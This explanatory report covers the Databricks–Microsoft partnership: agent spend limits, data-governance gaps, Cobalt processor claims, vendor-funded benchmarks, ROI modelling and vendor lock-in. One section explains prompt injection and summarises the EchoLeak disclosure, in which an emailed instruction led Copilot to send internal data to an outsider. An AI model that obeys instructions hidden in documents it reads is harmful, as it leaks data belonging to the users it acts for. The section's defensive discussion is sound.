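### Limits on spending

Nasi, Leone and colleagues (2026), in *AI governance at Data + AI Summit 2026*, promised "hard spend caps" that automatically stop requests once a budget runs out. However, Databricks' *Set budgets and spend limits for Unity Gateway* instructs customers not to rely on the feature for "an absolute spend cap". The gateway works from an estimate of the cost and does not interrupt requests that are already running. For example, a user with a $100 limit who has spent $99.50 and has ten $1 requests running could end up spending $109.50 if all ten finish. The gateway can also block a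 user early if its estimate is too high.

Companies can combine a shared monthly spending limit with daily and monthly limits for each user. Databricks' *Manage budgets and cost controls for Genie* gives an example with $5,000 for the group and $100 for each user. If 60 users spend at the same rate, the shared money runs out when each has spent about $83. A shared limit that blocks usage would then stop all 60, so Databricks recommends blocking only at the individual limits and using the shared limit for warnings.

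Genie budgets count only AI model use, not the machines that run SQL queries, so an agent that keeps searching a very large table could stay within its budget while the computing bill grows. Gateway budgets also leave out reserved model capacity and requests that do not pass through the gateway.

Databricks uses these budgets for its own engineers' coding agents. It began with a single monthly limit, which between 500 and 1,000 engineers reached each month. According to Agrawal, Cao and colleagues, in *How Databricks manages its own coding agent spend with Unity AI Gateway*, that limit was too low for normal work and too high to catch a program that had run out of control. The company therefore added a daily limit. In simplified form, an engineer can spend up to:

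the smaller of (spending at the start of the day + daily limit) and (monthly limit)

With a daily limit of $100 and a monthly limit of $500, an engineer who has already spent $200 that month can spend another $100 that day, while one who has spent $450 can spend only $50. Engineers can raise the daily limit themselves by clicking a button to confirm that the spending is intentional, which a program left running overnight cannot do. Raising the monthly limit requires a manager's approval. Databricks expects only a handful of engineers to reach the daily limit each month, but it has not published results.

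### Where governed access has gaps

The permission checks work best when one person asks a question and reads the answer alone. They weaken when other people see the result or an agent uses someone else's identity.

**Saved artifacts.** Since 12 November, Genie One has been able to build slide decks and other visual pages, which Databricks calls artifacts. According to Databricks' release notes, each artifact stores a snapshot of its data, and anyone who can open it sees that data, even without access to the source tables. If the shop's owner shares slides on both regions with the North manager, the manager sees the southern sales that the row filter normally hides. The feature is in beta and is off until an administrator turns it on.

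A snapshot is useful for board meeting slides, which should be the same for every reader. Snowflake instead creates the data in a saved chart separately for each viewer, using that viewer's own permissions.

Genie One users can also share a whole chat, read-only, with everyone in the company's Databricks account. Databricks' *Chat in Genie One* does not mention any check of the readers' table permissions, so companies should test this before sharing chats that contain sensitive figures.

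**Definitions from outside sources.** Permission checks don't apply to snippets from external sources such as Power BI, which Databricks makes available to every user in the account. These snippets don't contain tables, but their definitions can be confidential. For example, "Revenue excludes the Leeds shop, which closes in March" would reveal the closure to every user. Only account administrators can add these sources, so they need to check the definitions for confidential information first.

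Everyone in a Teams channel can read Genie's replies by default, whatever their own permissions, but users and channel owners can make replies private. According to Databricks, a Databricks administrator can also turn off public replies for the whole workspace, which overrides the other settings but can take up to an hour to take effect. This stops people from reading replies that their own permissions wouldn't allow, but it also removes the shared discussion that makes Genie useful in a channel. Because replies are public by default, this protection depends on the administrator knowing about the setting.

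An agent built in Copilot Studio can query Databricks with either each user's credentials or its maker's. With the maker's credentials, every user can get the data the maker is allowed to see. If a finance manager builds the agent this way, a sales trainee could use it to read the finance manager's tables. Microsoft advises makers to confirm that their own access is suitable for everyone who will use the agent. Using each user's credentials avoids the problem.

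**Agents outside the gateway.** The gateway can control only the calls that reach it. Agrawal and colleagues write that none of their spending controls would work unless all agent traffic went through one point. Since September, companies have been able to configure coding agents centrally and install the settings on employees' computers. An employee who runs an agent through a private AI subscription on a private laptop can still avoid these settings. If that agent queries a Databricks table, Unity Catalog still checks the employee's permissions. If the employee has downloaded the table as a file, neither Unity Catalog nor the gateway can control what the agent does with it.

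Administrators can let the gateway forward requests unchanged to an outside model provider. Databricks does not apply service policies to these requests, even though they pass through the gateway.

### Instructions hidden in documents

An agent that reads documents, emails or web pages may encounter text written to influence it, a risk called prompt injection. The language model receives both the user's request and the document as text, and it cannot always separate the instructions it should follow from the rest. Permissions limit the damage but do not prevent it, because the agent acts with the rights of the user who asked it to read the document.

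In June 2025 the security company Aim Security disclosed a weakness of this kind in Microsoft 365 Copilot and named it EchoLeak. An outsider could send an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. When the employee later asked Copilot a question, Copilot could read the email and send internal data to the outsider, without the employee clicking anything. Microsoft said the fault had affected no customers and fixed it on its own servers, so customers didn't have to install an update.

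Databricks' gateway can check tool calls and their results for such instructions. Checking the results can keep a suspicious document from reaching the agent. The checks rely on an AI model's judgement, so they can miss an attack or block a harmless document. Companies still need to limit what an agent can reach, and requiring approval for emails and file changes lets a person stop an action nobody requested.

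### What Microsoft's Purview and Agent 365 cover

Microsoft sells its own controls for agents. Purview protects sensitive information and keeps records for audits, while Agent 365 lets administrators see and manage a company's agents. Miller, an analyst at Directions on Microsoft, describes Agent 365 in *Agent 365* (2025) as a set of features from several Microsoft products, including Purview, rather than a separate service. Agent 365 became generally available on 1 May 2026, although some features remained in preview. By 17 November, companies had registered more than 50 million agents in it, according to Microsoft (2026).

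These products overlap with Databricks' controls:

| Task | Databricks | Microsoft |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to data | Unity Catalog, down to rows and columns | Purview, through sensitivity labels and rules against data leaks |
| Block an agent's action | Service policies in the gateway | Defender, which can block malicious tool calls |
| Record what agents do | The gateway's log | Purview's audit log |
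| Control agents' identities | Permissions for each user or software account | Entra, which can restrict access according to risk |

A company that uses Genie through Copilot Cowork may need both Unity Catalog and Purview. Unity Catalog determines whether the user may run the query. Once Cowork has put a figure from the query into a Word document, Unity Catalog no longer controls who reads it, but Purview can restrict the document if it has a suitable label. Purview's rules against data leaks now extend to Cowork, according to *Things to Know About Microsoft Purview* (2026) on the Information security and compliance blog.

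Agent 365 can also help with agents that do not go through Databricks' gateway. In May, Microsoft (2026) said companies in an early-access programme could find the OpenClaw agent on Windows computers and block common ways of running it. Microsoft planned to extend this to Claude Code and GitHub Copilot's command-line agent. These controls do not cover an employee's private laptop that the company does not manage.

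The overlap means more work for administrators. A rule in Purview does not automatically apply in Unity Catalog, so a company has to decide which system controls each step and test the points where data passes between them. It may also need another licence, since Purview's monitoring of agents requires Agent 365 or the Microsoft 365 E7 plan, according to Microsoft (2026). Microsoft says Agent 365 covers agents from other companies, but customers should check that Genie appears in their own list before relying on that coverage.

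## Prices, Arm processors and measured returns for customers

The July 2026 announcement promises customers cost efficiency, meaning a low cost per finished job. That cost depends on the hourly price of the machines and how long the job takes. Microsoft has paid for two relevant studies. In one, Azure Databricks ran a set of queries faster than Databricks on AWS. In the other, a hypothetical company saved far more than it spent by replacing its own data centres. Neither study measured the effect of Microsoft's Arm processors or of better AI answers.

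### Cost per finished job

Suppose the small shop can rent a slow machine for $1.00 an hour or a fast one for $1.50. Its nightly sales report takes three hours on the slow machine and an hour and a half on the fast one:

- slow machine: 3 × $1.00 = $3.00 per report
- fast machine: 1.5 × $1.50 = $2.25 per report

The fast machine costs 50% more per hour but 25% less per report.

Failed runs and idle time also raise the cost of each finished job. If every tenth run fails near the end, the shop pays for ten runs to get nine reports. A wrong answer from Genie also counts as an unfinished job, so cost per correct answer is a more useful measure than cost per question.

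### What customers pay for

Customers who choose their own machines pay for machine-hours and DBUs, while the price of a serverless DBU includes the machines. The price of a DBU also depends on the kind of work, so two jobs that use the same number of DBUs can cost different amounts.

Genie moved to pay-as-you-go pricing on 6 July 2026, with no fixed fee per user. According to Microsoft (2026), each user gets 150 DBUs of AI model use free every month, worth about $10.50 in the US East region, or $0.07 per DBU.

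Suppose a company has 40 Genie users. In one month, 30 of them use 60 DBUs each, eight use 200 and two use 1,000. The 30 light users stay within their allowance. The others exceed theirs by 50 and 850 DBUs each:

8 × 50 + 2 × 850 = 2,100 DBUs

2,100 × $0.07 = $147

Together, the 40 people used 5,400 DBUs, less than their combined allowance of 6,000. But Microsoft's wording suggests that one user's unused allowance doesn't cover another's extra use. If so, the company still owes $147.

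The company also pays for the machines that run Genie's SQL queries and for its other work. In the example below, it runs a nightly job on ten of the common machines that use 0.75 DBUs an hour. The Genie price is a list price. The others are round numbers for illustration, and real prices vary by region and customer discount.

| Item | Monthly use | Price | Monthly cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines for the nightly job | 10 × 2 hours × 30 nights = 600 hours | $0.20 per hour | $120 |
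| DBUs for the nightly job | 600 × 0.75 = 450 DBUs | $0.30 per DBU | $135 |
| Serverless machines for Genie's queries | 200 DBUs | $0.70 per DBU | $140 |
| Genie's AI use above the allowance | 2,100 DBUs | $0.07 per DBU | $147 |
| Storage | | | $20 |
| **Total** | | | **$562** |

Genie's AI use accounts for about three-quarters of the DBUs on this bill but only about a quarter of the cost, so a manager who tracked only DBUs would misjudge where the money goes.

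The research firm Forrester modelled a large company with 10 petabytes (10 million gigabytes) of data and 1,650 users. Once fully moved to Azure Databricks, the company pays $1.525 million a year for the platform and machines, after a discount for a three-year commitment, and $1.375 million for storage and networking. The total is about $242,000 a month, and nearly half of that is for storage and networking, which are not billed in DBUs.

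### Why AI needs ordinary processors

When the fitness company's director asks Genie for the number of active users, a language model running on AI chips generates a SQL query, which ordinary processors then usually run. The model produces each word of the query by multiplying very large sets of numbers, and AI chips can do many of these multiplications at once. Running the query involves reading and unpacking files, discarding rows that don't match, and counting members.

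Ordinary processors also run the agent's own program. *Ignite 2026* (Kishan, 2026) lists organising tasks, retrieving data and connecting services as work that these processors do for AI agents. Companies often run the code that agents write in a sandbox, a closed-off environment that limits what the code can reach, and each sandbox uses processor time and memory. An agent that tries several lines of analysis may run several queries where a human analyst would run one, so wider use of AI can increase a company's bill for ordinary computing.

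Arm is a British company that designs processors and licenses the designs to other companies. Arm is also the name of the instruction set these processors use, meaning the basic commands they can carry out, such as adding two numbers. Most desktop computers and many servers use Intel and AMD chips with a different instruction set, x86. A program compiled for x86 does not run directly on an Arm chip, so its developers have to produce an Arm version.

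Software compatibility with Arm is less of a problem than it used to be. The maintainers of Ubuntu, a free operating system common on servers, build and test more than 95% of its software collection for Arm, according to *Ubuntu and Ubuntu Pro on Azure Cobalt 200 VMs* (Jehudi, 2026). An analyst who writes SQL in Databricks does not need to change anything, but a data team that has added its own compiled software may need to rebuild it.

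### Cobalt 100 and Cobalt 200

Microsoft designs its Cobalt processors around cores licensed from Arm. A core is the part of a processor that carries out instructions, and a chip with more cores can do more tasks at once.

| | Cobalt 100 | Cobalt 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Cores | 128 | 132 |
| Core design | Neoverse N2 | Neoverse V3 |
| Generally available since | October 2024 | November 2026 |
| Azure regions | 32 | 14, with 23 planned by the end of 2026 |

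The number of cores rose by only 3%. heise online's *Azure Cobalt 200* attributes the performance gain to stronger cores and more cache, the small, fast memory on the chip. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes Cobalt 200 with its 3-nanometre process, which *Announcing Cobalt 200* (Bilgin and Stemen, 2025) credits with improving energy efficiency. Electricity is a significant part of a cloud server's lifetime cost, so better efficiency helps Microsoft even if customers never notice it.

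Cobalt 200 encrypts memory by default, using a custom memory controller, the circuit that moves data between the processor and its memory. Bilgin and Stemen describe the effect on speed as negligible.

The chip also has separate circuits for compression and encryption. More than 30% of the cloud workloads Microsoft studied made significant use of one of these operations. The circuits could help Databricks, which stores tables in compressed files, but only if its software uses them.

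In July, Databricks only planned to adopt Cobalt 200. By 20 November, Kishan was naming Databricks among the customers "already seeing gains on real workloads", so it had at least begun to try the chip. He gave no figure for Databricks' gains.

### What "up to 50% better performance" refers to

The July announcement gives no baseline for its claim that Cobalt 200 is 50% better. When Microsoft announced a preview of the chip in June, it made the comparison with the processor performance of Cobalt 100 virtual machines. The figure therefore doesn't show how Cobalt 200 compares with current chips from Intel, AMD or Amazon.

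The 50% figure began as a design goal. Microsoft's engineers wrote more than 140 benchmark variants based on how customers use Azure, including databases, web servers and data analytics. They simulated these on 2,800 combinations of design choices, such as the number of cores and cache size. Bilgin and Stemen reported that the chosen design was more than 50% faster than Cobalt 100.

Microsoft has since published maximum gains for particular kinds of work. The November figures come from Spcnet.it's *Azure Cobalt 200* (2026).

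| Work | Maximum gain, June 2026 | Maximum gain, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 135% | 90% |
| Web serving | 40% | 50% |
| Caching | 80% | |
| Encrypted communication | 45% | |
| Java programs | | 60% |
| Tools run by AI agents | | 50% |

Some of these gains are well above the headline figure of 50%. But the maximum gain for databases fell by a third between June and November, which suggests that it depends heavily on the test. Spcnet.it warns that the numbers come from Microsoft's own services and selected customers and do not guarantee the same result elsewhere. One of those customers, the travel technology company Amadeus, reported just over 30% more flight searches in the same time. Neither list includes Databricks or data analytics in general.

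Speed also depends on whether customers fix Cobalt 200 at 3.2 gigahertz (billions of cycles a second) or let it rise to as much as 3.6. Microsoft puts the gain from the faster mode at up to 12%, but speeds then vary more between cores. If two machines are compared in different modes, part of the difference may come from the setting.

In 2024 Microsoft advertised machines with its older chip, Cobalt 100, as having up to 50% better "price performance" than the previous generation. Price performance is the amount of work a customer gets for each dollar, so that claim takes price into account, while the similar-sounding claim for Cobalt 200 covers only speed.

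### When faster processors lower the bill

A processor that is 50% faster finishes a job in 1 ÷ 1.5, or two-thirds, of the time. The cost per job falls by a third only if the price per hour stays the same:

| Change in hourly price | Cost per job compared with before | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 ÷ 1.5 = 0.67 | 33% cheaper |
| 20% higher | 1.2 ÷ 1.5 = 0.80 | 20% cheaper |
| 50% higher | 1.5 ÷ 1.5 = 1.00 | No saving |
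| 60% higher | 1.6 ÷ 1.5 = 1.07 | 7% more expensive |

Microsoft gave no prices when it announced Cobalt 200 in June. On Databricks, the hourly price has two parts, the machine and the DBUs it uses. In the example bill, one run of the nightly job costs $4.00 for 20 machine-hours and $4.50 for 15 DBUs, or $8.50 in total. If the machines became 50% faster and neither hourly price changed, the run would cost $5.67. If the faster machines also cost 20% more per hour and used 50% more DBUs per hour, the run would cost $3.20 for the machines and $4.50 for DBUs, or $7.70 in total. The job would then take a third less time but cost only 9% less.

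An older test by Intel found a similar gap with Photon, Databricks' faster query engine. On one terabyte of data, a group of Azure machines took 65% less time with Photon but cost only 35% less. Each hour with Photon must therefore have cost about 86% more (0.65 ÷ 0.35 = 1.86).

Serverless customers save money only if a job uses fewer DBUs on the new chip or if the price of a DBU falls. Kishan wrote that chips such as Cobalt 200 lower the cost of delivering Microsoft's AI and data services. Microsoft can keep that saving or pass it on to customers, and Databricks can do the same with any savings from its own use of Cobalt.

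### The speed test against Databricks on AWS

The testing firm Principled Technologies compared Azure Databricks with Databricks on AWS in April 2025. Its *Unlock faster insights with Azure Databricks* (2025) advertises "up to 21.1% less time" on Azure. Microsoft calls the firm independent in a blog post about the result, but the firm discloses that Microsoft commissioned the work.

The testers generated 10 terabytes of artificial data and ran 99 complex queries on it. They based the queries on TPC-DS, a standard benchmark that imitates a retailer's data analysis. Each cloud had 20 machines to process the data and a larger one to coordinate them. In one test, a single stream ran the queries one after another. In the other, four streams ran at the same time, each going through all 99 queries in a random order. The testers ran each test three times and reported the middle result.

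Principled Technologies' *The science behind the report* (2025) gives the times with and without autoscaling, which adds machines when there is more work and removes them when there is less.

| Test | Autoscaling | Azure | AWS | Time saved on Azure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One stream | Off | 1,972 seconds | 2,501 seconds | 21.1% |
| One stream | On | 2,662 seconds | 3,073 seconds | 13.4% |
| Four streams | Off | 5,322 seconds | 5,876 seconds | 9.4% |
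| Four streams | On | 5,884 seconds | 6,349 seconds | 7.3% |

Azure won all four comparisons, but the advertised figure is the largest of the four. A company that has many analysts working at once and uses autoscaling to save money would be closer to the 7.3% case.

The Azure and Amazon tests ran the same version of Databricks with Photon switched on, using machines with the same number of virtual processors, the same amount of memory and very similar Intel Xeon chips. However, the testers kept the data in Azure's premium class of storage and in Amazon's standard class. Premium storage responds faster and costs more, so it may explain part of Azure's lead.

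The firm did not report what the runs cost. With autoscaling off, the single stream ran 27% faster on Azure (2,501 ÷ 1,972 = 1.27), and the four streams ran 10% faster. Azure would have been cheaper per job only if its total hourly price, including storage, was less than 27% above Amazon's for the single stream, or less than 10% above it for the four streams. The machines used Intel processors, so the test is not evidence for or against the claims about Cobalt.

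### Forrester's model of a 331% return

Microsoft also commissioned Forrester to estimate what customers gain from Azure Databricks. Microsoft dates the study June 2026, but Forrester dates it July. Forrester interviewed four managers at large companies that use the service. Microsoft supplied their names but did not take part in the interviews, and Forrester kept editorial control.

Forrester used these interviews to build a composite, an imaginary company with $6 billion in annual revenue and 30,000 employees. Before the move, the company runs a mixture of old databases in its own two data centres. Forrester estimated the benefits and costs over three years, then reduced the benefits by 10–15% and raised the costs by 5–10% to allow for uncertainty. It also discounted later years at 10% a year, so $1.10 received a year from now counts as $1.00 today.

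| Source of benefit | Value over three years | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| More productive staff | $38.96 million | By the third year, technical staff are 25% more productive and other data users 20% |
| Lower infrastructure costs | $19.89 million | The company closes both data centres |
| Fewer outages | $11.39 million | Unplanned downtime falls from 50 hours a year to 1 |
| Old licences and database administrators | $5.36 million | The company drops $2.5 million a year in licences and gives five administrators other work |
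| **Total** | **$75.60 million** | |

The costs are $5.94 million for Azure Databricks, including storage and networking, and $11.58 million for migration and administration, which makes $17.52 million. The return on investment is the net benefit divided by the cost:

($75.60 million − $17.52 million) ÷ $17.52 million ≈ 3.31, or 331%

Two-thirds of the cost of the change is staff time, mostly for moving data and rebuilding the processes that prepare it. A company that compared suppliers only by price per DBU would miss most of that cost.

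The largest benefit is also the hardest to check. For the third year, Forrester calculated it like this:

- 150 technical staff × $170,000 × 25% = $6.4 million
- 1,500 other data users × $120,000 × 20% = $36.0 million
- half of the total, on the assumption that staff put half the time they save to productive use = $21.2 million
- 10% less for uncertainty = $19.1 million

About 85% of this comes from the 1,500 other users, such as finance staff and analysts, who mostly see the data through reports. The time they save brings the company cash only if it then needs fewer people or earns more from their work. Without the productivity benefit, the return falls from 331% to 109%.

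Forrester may also have counted some benefits twice. It attributes part of the productivity gain to engineers spending less time on failures, but its $125,000 estimate for the cost of an hour of downtime also includes $60,000 for data staff who can't work normally and $15,000 for technicians who fix the fault.

The infrastructure saving depends on the systems a company already has. One interviewee's company had sized its own systems for the busiest periods and used only 10% or 20% of them for most of the year. At that level of use, each hour of useful computing costs five to ten times as much as it would on fully used machines, so paying only for what it uses can save a lot. A company that already rents its computing by the hour has no data centres to close, so it should save less. Forrester warns against using the study to compare competing products, and the 331% figure doesn't show whether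 Azure Databricks is a better buy than Snowflake or Microsoft Fabric.

The study reports a payback period, the time until the benefits cover the initial cost, of under six months. Based on Forrester's figures, it would be about four and a half months from launch if the first year's benefits arrive evenly. But in the model, 50 technical staff spend most of their time on the migration for six months before launch, so the company would break even 10 or 11 months after that work starts.

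Microsoft wrote in the blog post that the returns "come down to one thing", namely that Azure Databricks is a first-party service, but Forrester listed first-party integration among the benefits it did not quantify. An earlier study by Forrester (2021), which Databricks commissioned, estimated a return of 417% for the Databricks platform in general, so Forrester's method can produce a return of this size without relying on Microsoft's version of the product. The two studies modelled different companies, so the higher figure doesn't show that the platform was a better investment in 2021.

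None of the four benefits separately measures better AI answers. One interviewee praised Genie for turning a plain question into SQL. This may have contributed to the productivity estimates, but Forrester did not separate its effect. The interviewees "deliberately downplayed current AI ROI" and described Azure Databricks as preparation for AI they would use later. The study therefore doesn't test the claim that business context makes AI more valuable. To test it, Forrester would have had to compare companies or departments that used Genie with and without Genie Ontology. Databricks launched Genie Ontology only in the month Microsoft gives for the study.

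## Competition between the partners and customers' dependence on them

Microsoft sells Azure Databricks alongside Microsoft Fabric, its own competing data platform. In November 2026 it also released Microsoft IQ, a group of context products that overlap with Genie Ontology. The partnership still benefits both companies, because Microsoft keeps business on Azure that might otherwise go to another cloud, and Databricks reaches Microsoft's customers. A customer that wants to leave can take its tables fairly easily, but its definitions, permissions and agents are harder to move.

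### How the companies can be partners and rivals

Suppose a company spends $100 a month on a data platform, and about half of a typical Databricks bill pays for machines and storage. Microsoft's income depends on what the company chooses:

- **Fabric:** Microsoft gets the whole $100.
- **Azure Databricks:** Microsoft gets $50 for machines and storage, plus an undisclosed share of the $50 for DBUs.
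- **Databricks on AWS:** Microsoft gets nothing.

Microsoft would probably prefer to sell Fabric, but it is better off if a customer uses Azure Databricks than if the customer leaves for Amazon. Databricks earns DBU revenue on all three clouds, so it loses the customer only if the customer chooses Fabric.

Many companies use both Fabric and Databricks. Snodgrass says Fabric both competes with Databricks and complements it. For example, a company can prepare its data in Databricks and show the results in Power BI, which is part of Fabric.

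### What each company gains

Besides renting out machines, Microsoft gains a likely buyer for Power BI, Foundry and Copilot in each Databricks customer, because data that stays on Azure is easier to connect to those products. Databricks' own operations also add a large workload, and Microsoft gains a well-known customer for its Cobalt processors.

The partnership gives Databricks access to Microsoft's sales force as well as its own. A company with an Azure agreement can start using Azure Databricks without negotiating a new contract, and Microsoft's name may reassure buyers who hesitate to rely on a private company. According to Databricks, the partners already had thousands of joint customers in June 2025. The links to Teams, Excel and Copilot could also bring Genie to office workers who never open Databricks.

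Databricks did not need the deal to survive. On 16 July, a week before the partnership announcement, Databricks (2026) said it was raising money at a valuation of $188 billion. It closed the round in August at $190 billion, which Stanciuc calculated was 42% above its valuation six months earlier. Databricks also reported that its revenue run-rate had grown by more than 80% in a year. If the run-rate was $7 billion, it would have been at most about $3.9 billion a year earlier.

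Databricks is a valuable customer for Azure, but Azure is much larger and does not depend on it. Microsoft reported that Azure's revenue passed $75 billion in the year to June 2025, up 34%. Even if Databricks' customers spent $7 billion a year renting machines, all of them from Microsoft, that would be less than a tenth of that revenue.

### Fabric and Azure Databricks by function

The two platforms do many of the same jobs:

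| Function | Microsoft Fabric | Azure Databricks |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | OneLake | Delta Lake tables, usually in Azure's general storage |
| Analysis with SQL | Fabric Data Warehouse | SQL warehouses |
| Charts and reports | Power BI | Its own dashboards, or Power BI |
| Business definitions | Fabric IQ | Genie Ontology |
| Questions in ordinary language | Fabric data agents and Copilot | Genie |
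| Payment | Computing capacity | DBUs, plus machines in the older design |
| Clouds that run the platform | Azure | Azure, AWS and Google Cloud |

Fabric suits a company whose staff already work in Power BI. Databricks grew out of Spark, so it appeals more to engineers who process very large amounts of data or build AI models. A company that wants to be able to change clouds can take the Databricks platform with it, but not Fabric (see the last row of the table).

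The competition has spread to databases that run applications, which record individual events such as a sale, whereas data warehouses analyse many events at once. Databricks sells Lakebase, a version of the open-source database PostgreSQL for AI agents. Lakebase's revenue run-rate had passed $100 million by August. In June Microsoft released a public preview of Azure HorizonDB, also a PostgreSQL database for AI applications, which connects directly to Fabric. At the same time it introduced Rayfin, a free tool that lets developers and coding agents deploy new applications directly to Fabric. Data from those applications is then stored first in OneLake, and Databricks has to access it there.

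Microsoft also competes on speed. It said that Fabric Data Warehouse, using Nvidia's AI chips, was up to seven times faster than three other companies' products with 64 simultaneous users. Microsoft ran the test itself in May and did not name the three companies, so outsiders cannot tell whether Databricks was one of them.

### Microsoft's own context products

Microsoft justifies its context products with almost the same argument as Databricks. In June it wrote that AI models were already good enough and that "the bottleneck is context". Its answer is Microsoft IQ, which has four parts:

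| Part | What it covers | Closest Databricks product |
|---|---|---|
| Fabric IQ | Business data, metrics and rules | Genie Ontology |
| Work IQ | People, collaboration and workflows | None, though Genie One can search Microsoft 365 |
| Foundry IQ | Documents and other unstructured content | Pages and Genie Search |
| Web IQ | Web pages, news and other outside information | None in Genie Ontology |

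Fabric IQ is the most direct competitor, and it has three layers. At the fitness company, OneLake would hold the `events` table. A semantic model, which the company may already have in Power BI, would define "active users" as members who finished a workout. An ontology would describe members, workouts and the relationship between them. Staff can connect the ontology to live data, so an agent could have warned them in August when the app stopped recording workouts.

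Microsoft and Databricks expect definitions to come from different places. *Announcements from the Microsoft Fabric Community Conference* (Serra, 2026) describes the task of Microsoft's Fabric IQ as "curating" business context, which means people select and maintain it. Databricks' Genie Ontology also has a curated part, but it fills the gaps with learned snippets. Fabric IQ's ontologies, which define entities, relationships and rules, are closer to what computer scientists usually mean by "ontology".

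Foundry IQ automates more of the work, but for documents. According to Microsoft's *Foundry IQ* (2026), the software reads a company's files, uses the company's ontology to link the people, contracts and products they mention, and records the source of every link. It can also sort documents by topic and propose an ontology for staff to review. An agent could follow the links from a regulation to the products it affects and then to their suppliers, even if no single document mentions all three. This feature was in preview in November.

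### The state of Fabric and Microsoft IQ in late 2026

Microsoft made two large sets of announcements in the autumn. Ulag presented the first in Barcelona in September, as work on a data foundation for Copilot and agents (*FabCon and SQLCon 2026*, Ulag, 2026). Ulag also co-wrote the 2025 article about the benefits of joining Databricks and OneLake, so the same Microsoft executive promotes both the partnership and its main competitor. *Fabric September 2026 Feature Summary* (murray-kp, 2026), Microsoft's monthly list, covers changes to governance, data integration, live data and Fabric IQ. Serra warns that Microsoft's keynotes and documentation were sometimes inconsistent about which features were finished.

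Microsoft IQ followed at the Ignite conference on 17 November. Kesselman (2026), in *Introducing the new Microsoft IQ*, calls it a "context management platform", and Brady (2026), in *What's new in Microsoft Foundry*, lists it as generally available. The most detailed account of its terms is a Japanese article, 日本時事新聞's *マイクロソフト、AIエージェント基盤「Microsoft IQ」を一般提供 Ignite 2026* (2026), which draws on Microsoft's own summary. Microsoft IQ requires no new contract and has no separate price tier. Agents from other companies can use it through MCP. Connections from Fabric IQ to ChatGPT and Claude were still in preview.

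Business plugins, which were available only in an early-access programme, let a company specify which sources, tools and procedures an agent should use for a department or project. A sales team in Leeds, for example, could inherit the sales department's rules and add its own. Microsoft labels these rules by sensitivity and records changes to them. Regulated companies want such a record, and Databricks does not yet offer a full one for what Genie learns.

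Microsoft has an advantage with companies that already pay for Fabric and Microsoft 365 because they don't need a new subscription, but the service isn't free. In June, Microsoft (2026) said that developers would pay for Work IQ's programming interfaces by usage and would not need Copilot licences.

A company that uses both sets of products may end up with conflicting definitions of the same term, which is the problem business context should solve. Suppose the fitness company's product department defines "active users" in a Databricks metric view, while marketing defines it in a Power BI semantic model. A director who asks how many active users there are gets 2 from Genie, but 4 if Copilot answers from Fabric IQ. Both definitions are approved. Genie's connection to Power BI, which is in preview, may reveal marketing's definition, but staff still have to decide which product holds the official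 version of each term.

### How unusual the agreement is

According to Allen, Databricks is allied with nearly all of the ten biggest cloud companies on the Cloud Wars website's list, including Google Cloud and Salesforce. Its 2024 agreement with AWS covers Amazon's AI chips, and its 2025 agreement with Google Cloud brought Google's Gemini models to the Databricks platform. Databricks also announced multi-year partnerships with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2025, which let customers use those companies' models on their Databricks data. Azure Databricks customers therefore do not have to use a Microsoft model.

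Microsoft also has close links with Snowflake, another data company. On 2 December 2026 Snowflake made a five-year commitment to Azure worth several billion dollars, according to Reuters' *Snowflake lifts annual product revenue forecast, deepens Microsoft Azure partnership* (2026). The deal also deepens the links between Snowflake's AI platform, Cortex, and Microsoft's Foundry and Copilot. Another aim is to make the two companies' data platforms work together better, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Snowflake investit plusieurs milliards de dollars dans Azure pour accélérer l'IA agentique* (2026), and Microsoft made a similar promise to Databricks in July.

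| Agreement | Length | Published value |
|---|---|---|
| Databricks and Microsoft, July 2026 | Into the 2030s | None |
| Snowflake and Microsoft, December 2026 | Five years | Several billion dollars |
| Snowflake and AWS, May 2026 | Five years | $6 billion |
| Snowflake and Anthropic, December 2025 | Several years | $200 million |

Snowflake's previous commitment to Azure was $1 billion over five years, or $200 million a year. If "several billion" means at least $2 billion, the new commitment is at least twice as large. The AWS commitment, which Snowflake called its largest to date when it signed in May, comes to $1.2 billion a year. The agreement with Anthropic, which Snowflake (2025) announced a year before the Azure deal, is much smaller and covers the use of Claude models on customers' data.

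The most distinctive part of Databricks' arrangement is its first-party status, which it had before the July agreement. Nothing in the reports of the Snowflake deal suggests that Microsoft will give Snowflake the same status. Databricks is also unusual in moving its own operations to Azure, but this is hard to compare with Snowflake's commitments because no sum has been published. Much of the July announcement was about integration with Copilot and Foundry, which Microsoft now seems to offer to several data companies.

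Snowflake is also becoming a closer competitor to Genie. In November, it added tools for business context and governance (Dotson, 2026, *Snowflake expands agentic AI platform with business context and governance tools*). Office workers using Copilot may soon be able to choose between answers from Genie, Snowflake and Fabric IQ.

### Dependence as the cost of leaving

A company depends on a supplier to the extent that leaving would be expensive. The cost includes moving data, rebuilding software, retraining staff, paying for two systems during the change and fixing what goes wrong. Dependence becomes a problem if the supplier raises its prices or lets the product decline, because the company may stay anyway.

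Customers of Azure Databricks depend on both Microsoft and Databricks. They can replace Microsoft as the seller by moving to Databricks on AWS, replace Databricks by moving to Microsoft Fabric, or replace both by moving to Snowflake on AWS.

### A move to another cloud

Suppose the fitness company moves from Azure Databricks to Databricks on AWS. It signs a contract with Databricks, which will now bill and support it directly, and opens an AWS account for storage and any machines it runs itself. It then has to deal with the following:

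1. **Tables.** The company copies its Delta Lake files to Amazon's storage. Databricks can read them there without conversion.
2. **Queries and programs.** Most SQL runs unchanged. Engineers have to replace storage addresses, passwords and connections to other Azure services.
3. **Written definitions.** Metric views and Pages consist mainly of text, so staff can recreate them in the new account. They have to restore the links to tables and certify the definitions again.
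4. **Learned snippets.** Databricks offers no export for these. Genie would have to extract them again from the dashboards and queries that the company has moved, and without the record of past use its ranking may differ at first.
5. **Permissions.** Unity Catalog works in the same way on AWS, but the company has to set up its users and groups and grant their rights again.
6. **Policies and agents.** Staff recreate the gateway's policies and their Genie Agents, then test them. They also have to reconnect Genie to Teams and Copilot.

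Most of the Databricks products should also be available outside Azure. Databricks lists Genie Code and Unity Gateway, for example, in its July release notes for AWS. Features may reach the clouds at different times, so a customer should check that the ones it relies on are available on the cloud it plans to use.

### A move to a rival platform

The tables are again the easiest part to move. Fabric can already read Databricks tables without copying them, so the company could move to Fabric one report at a time. Other platforms may need the files in a different open format, but software can convert them.

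The rest takes more work:

| What the company has | Databricks on another cloud | Rival platform |
|---|---|---|
| Tables | Copy | Copy, and convert if necessary |
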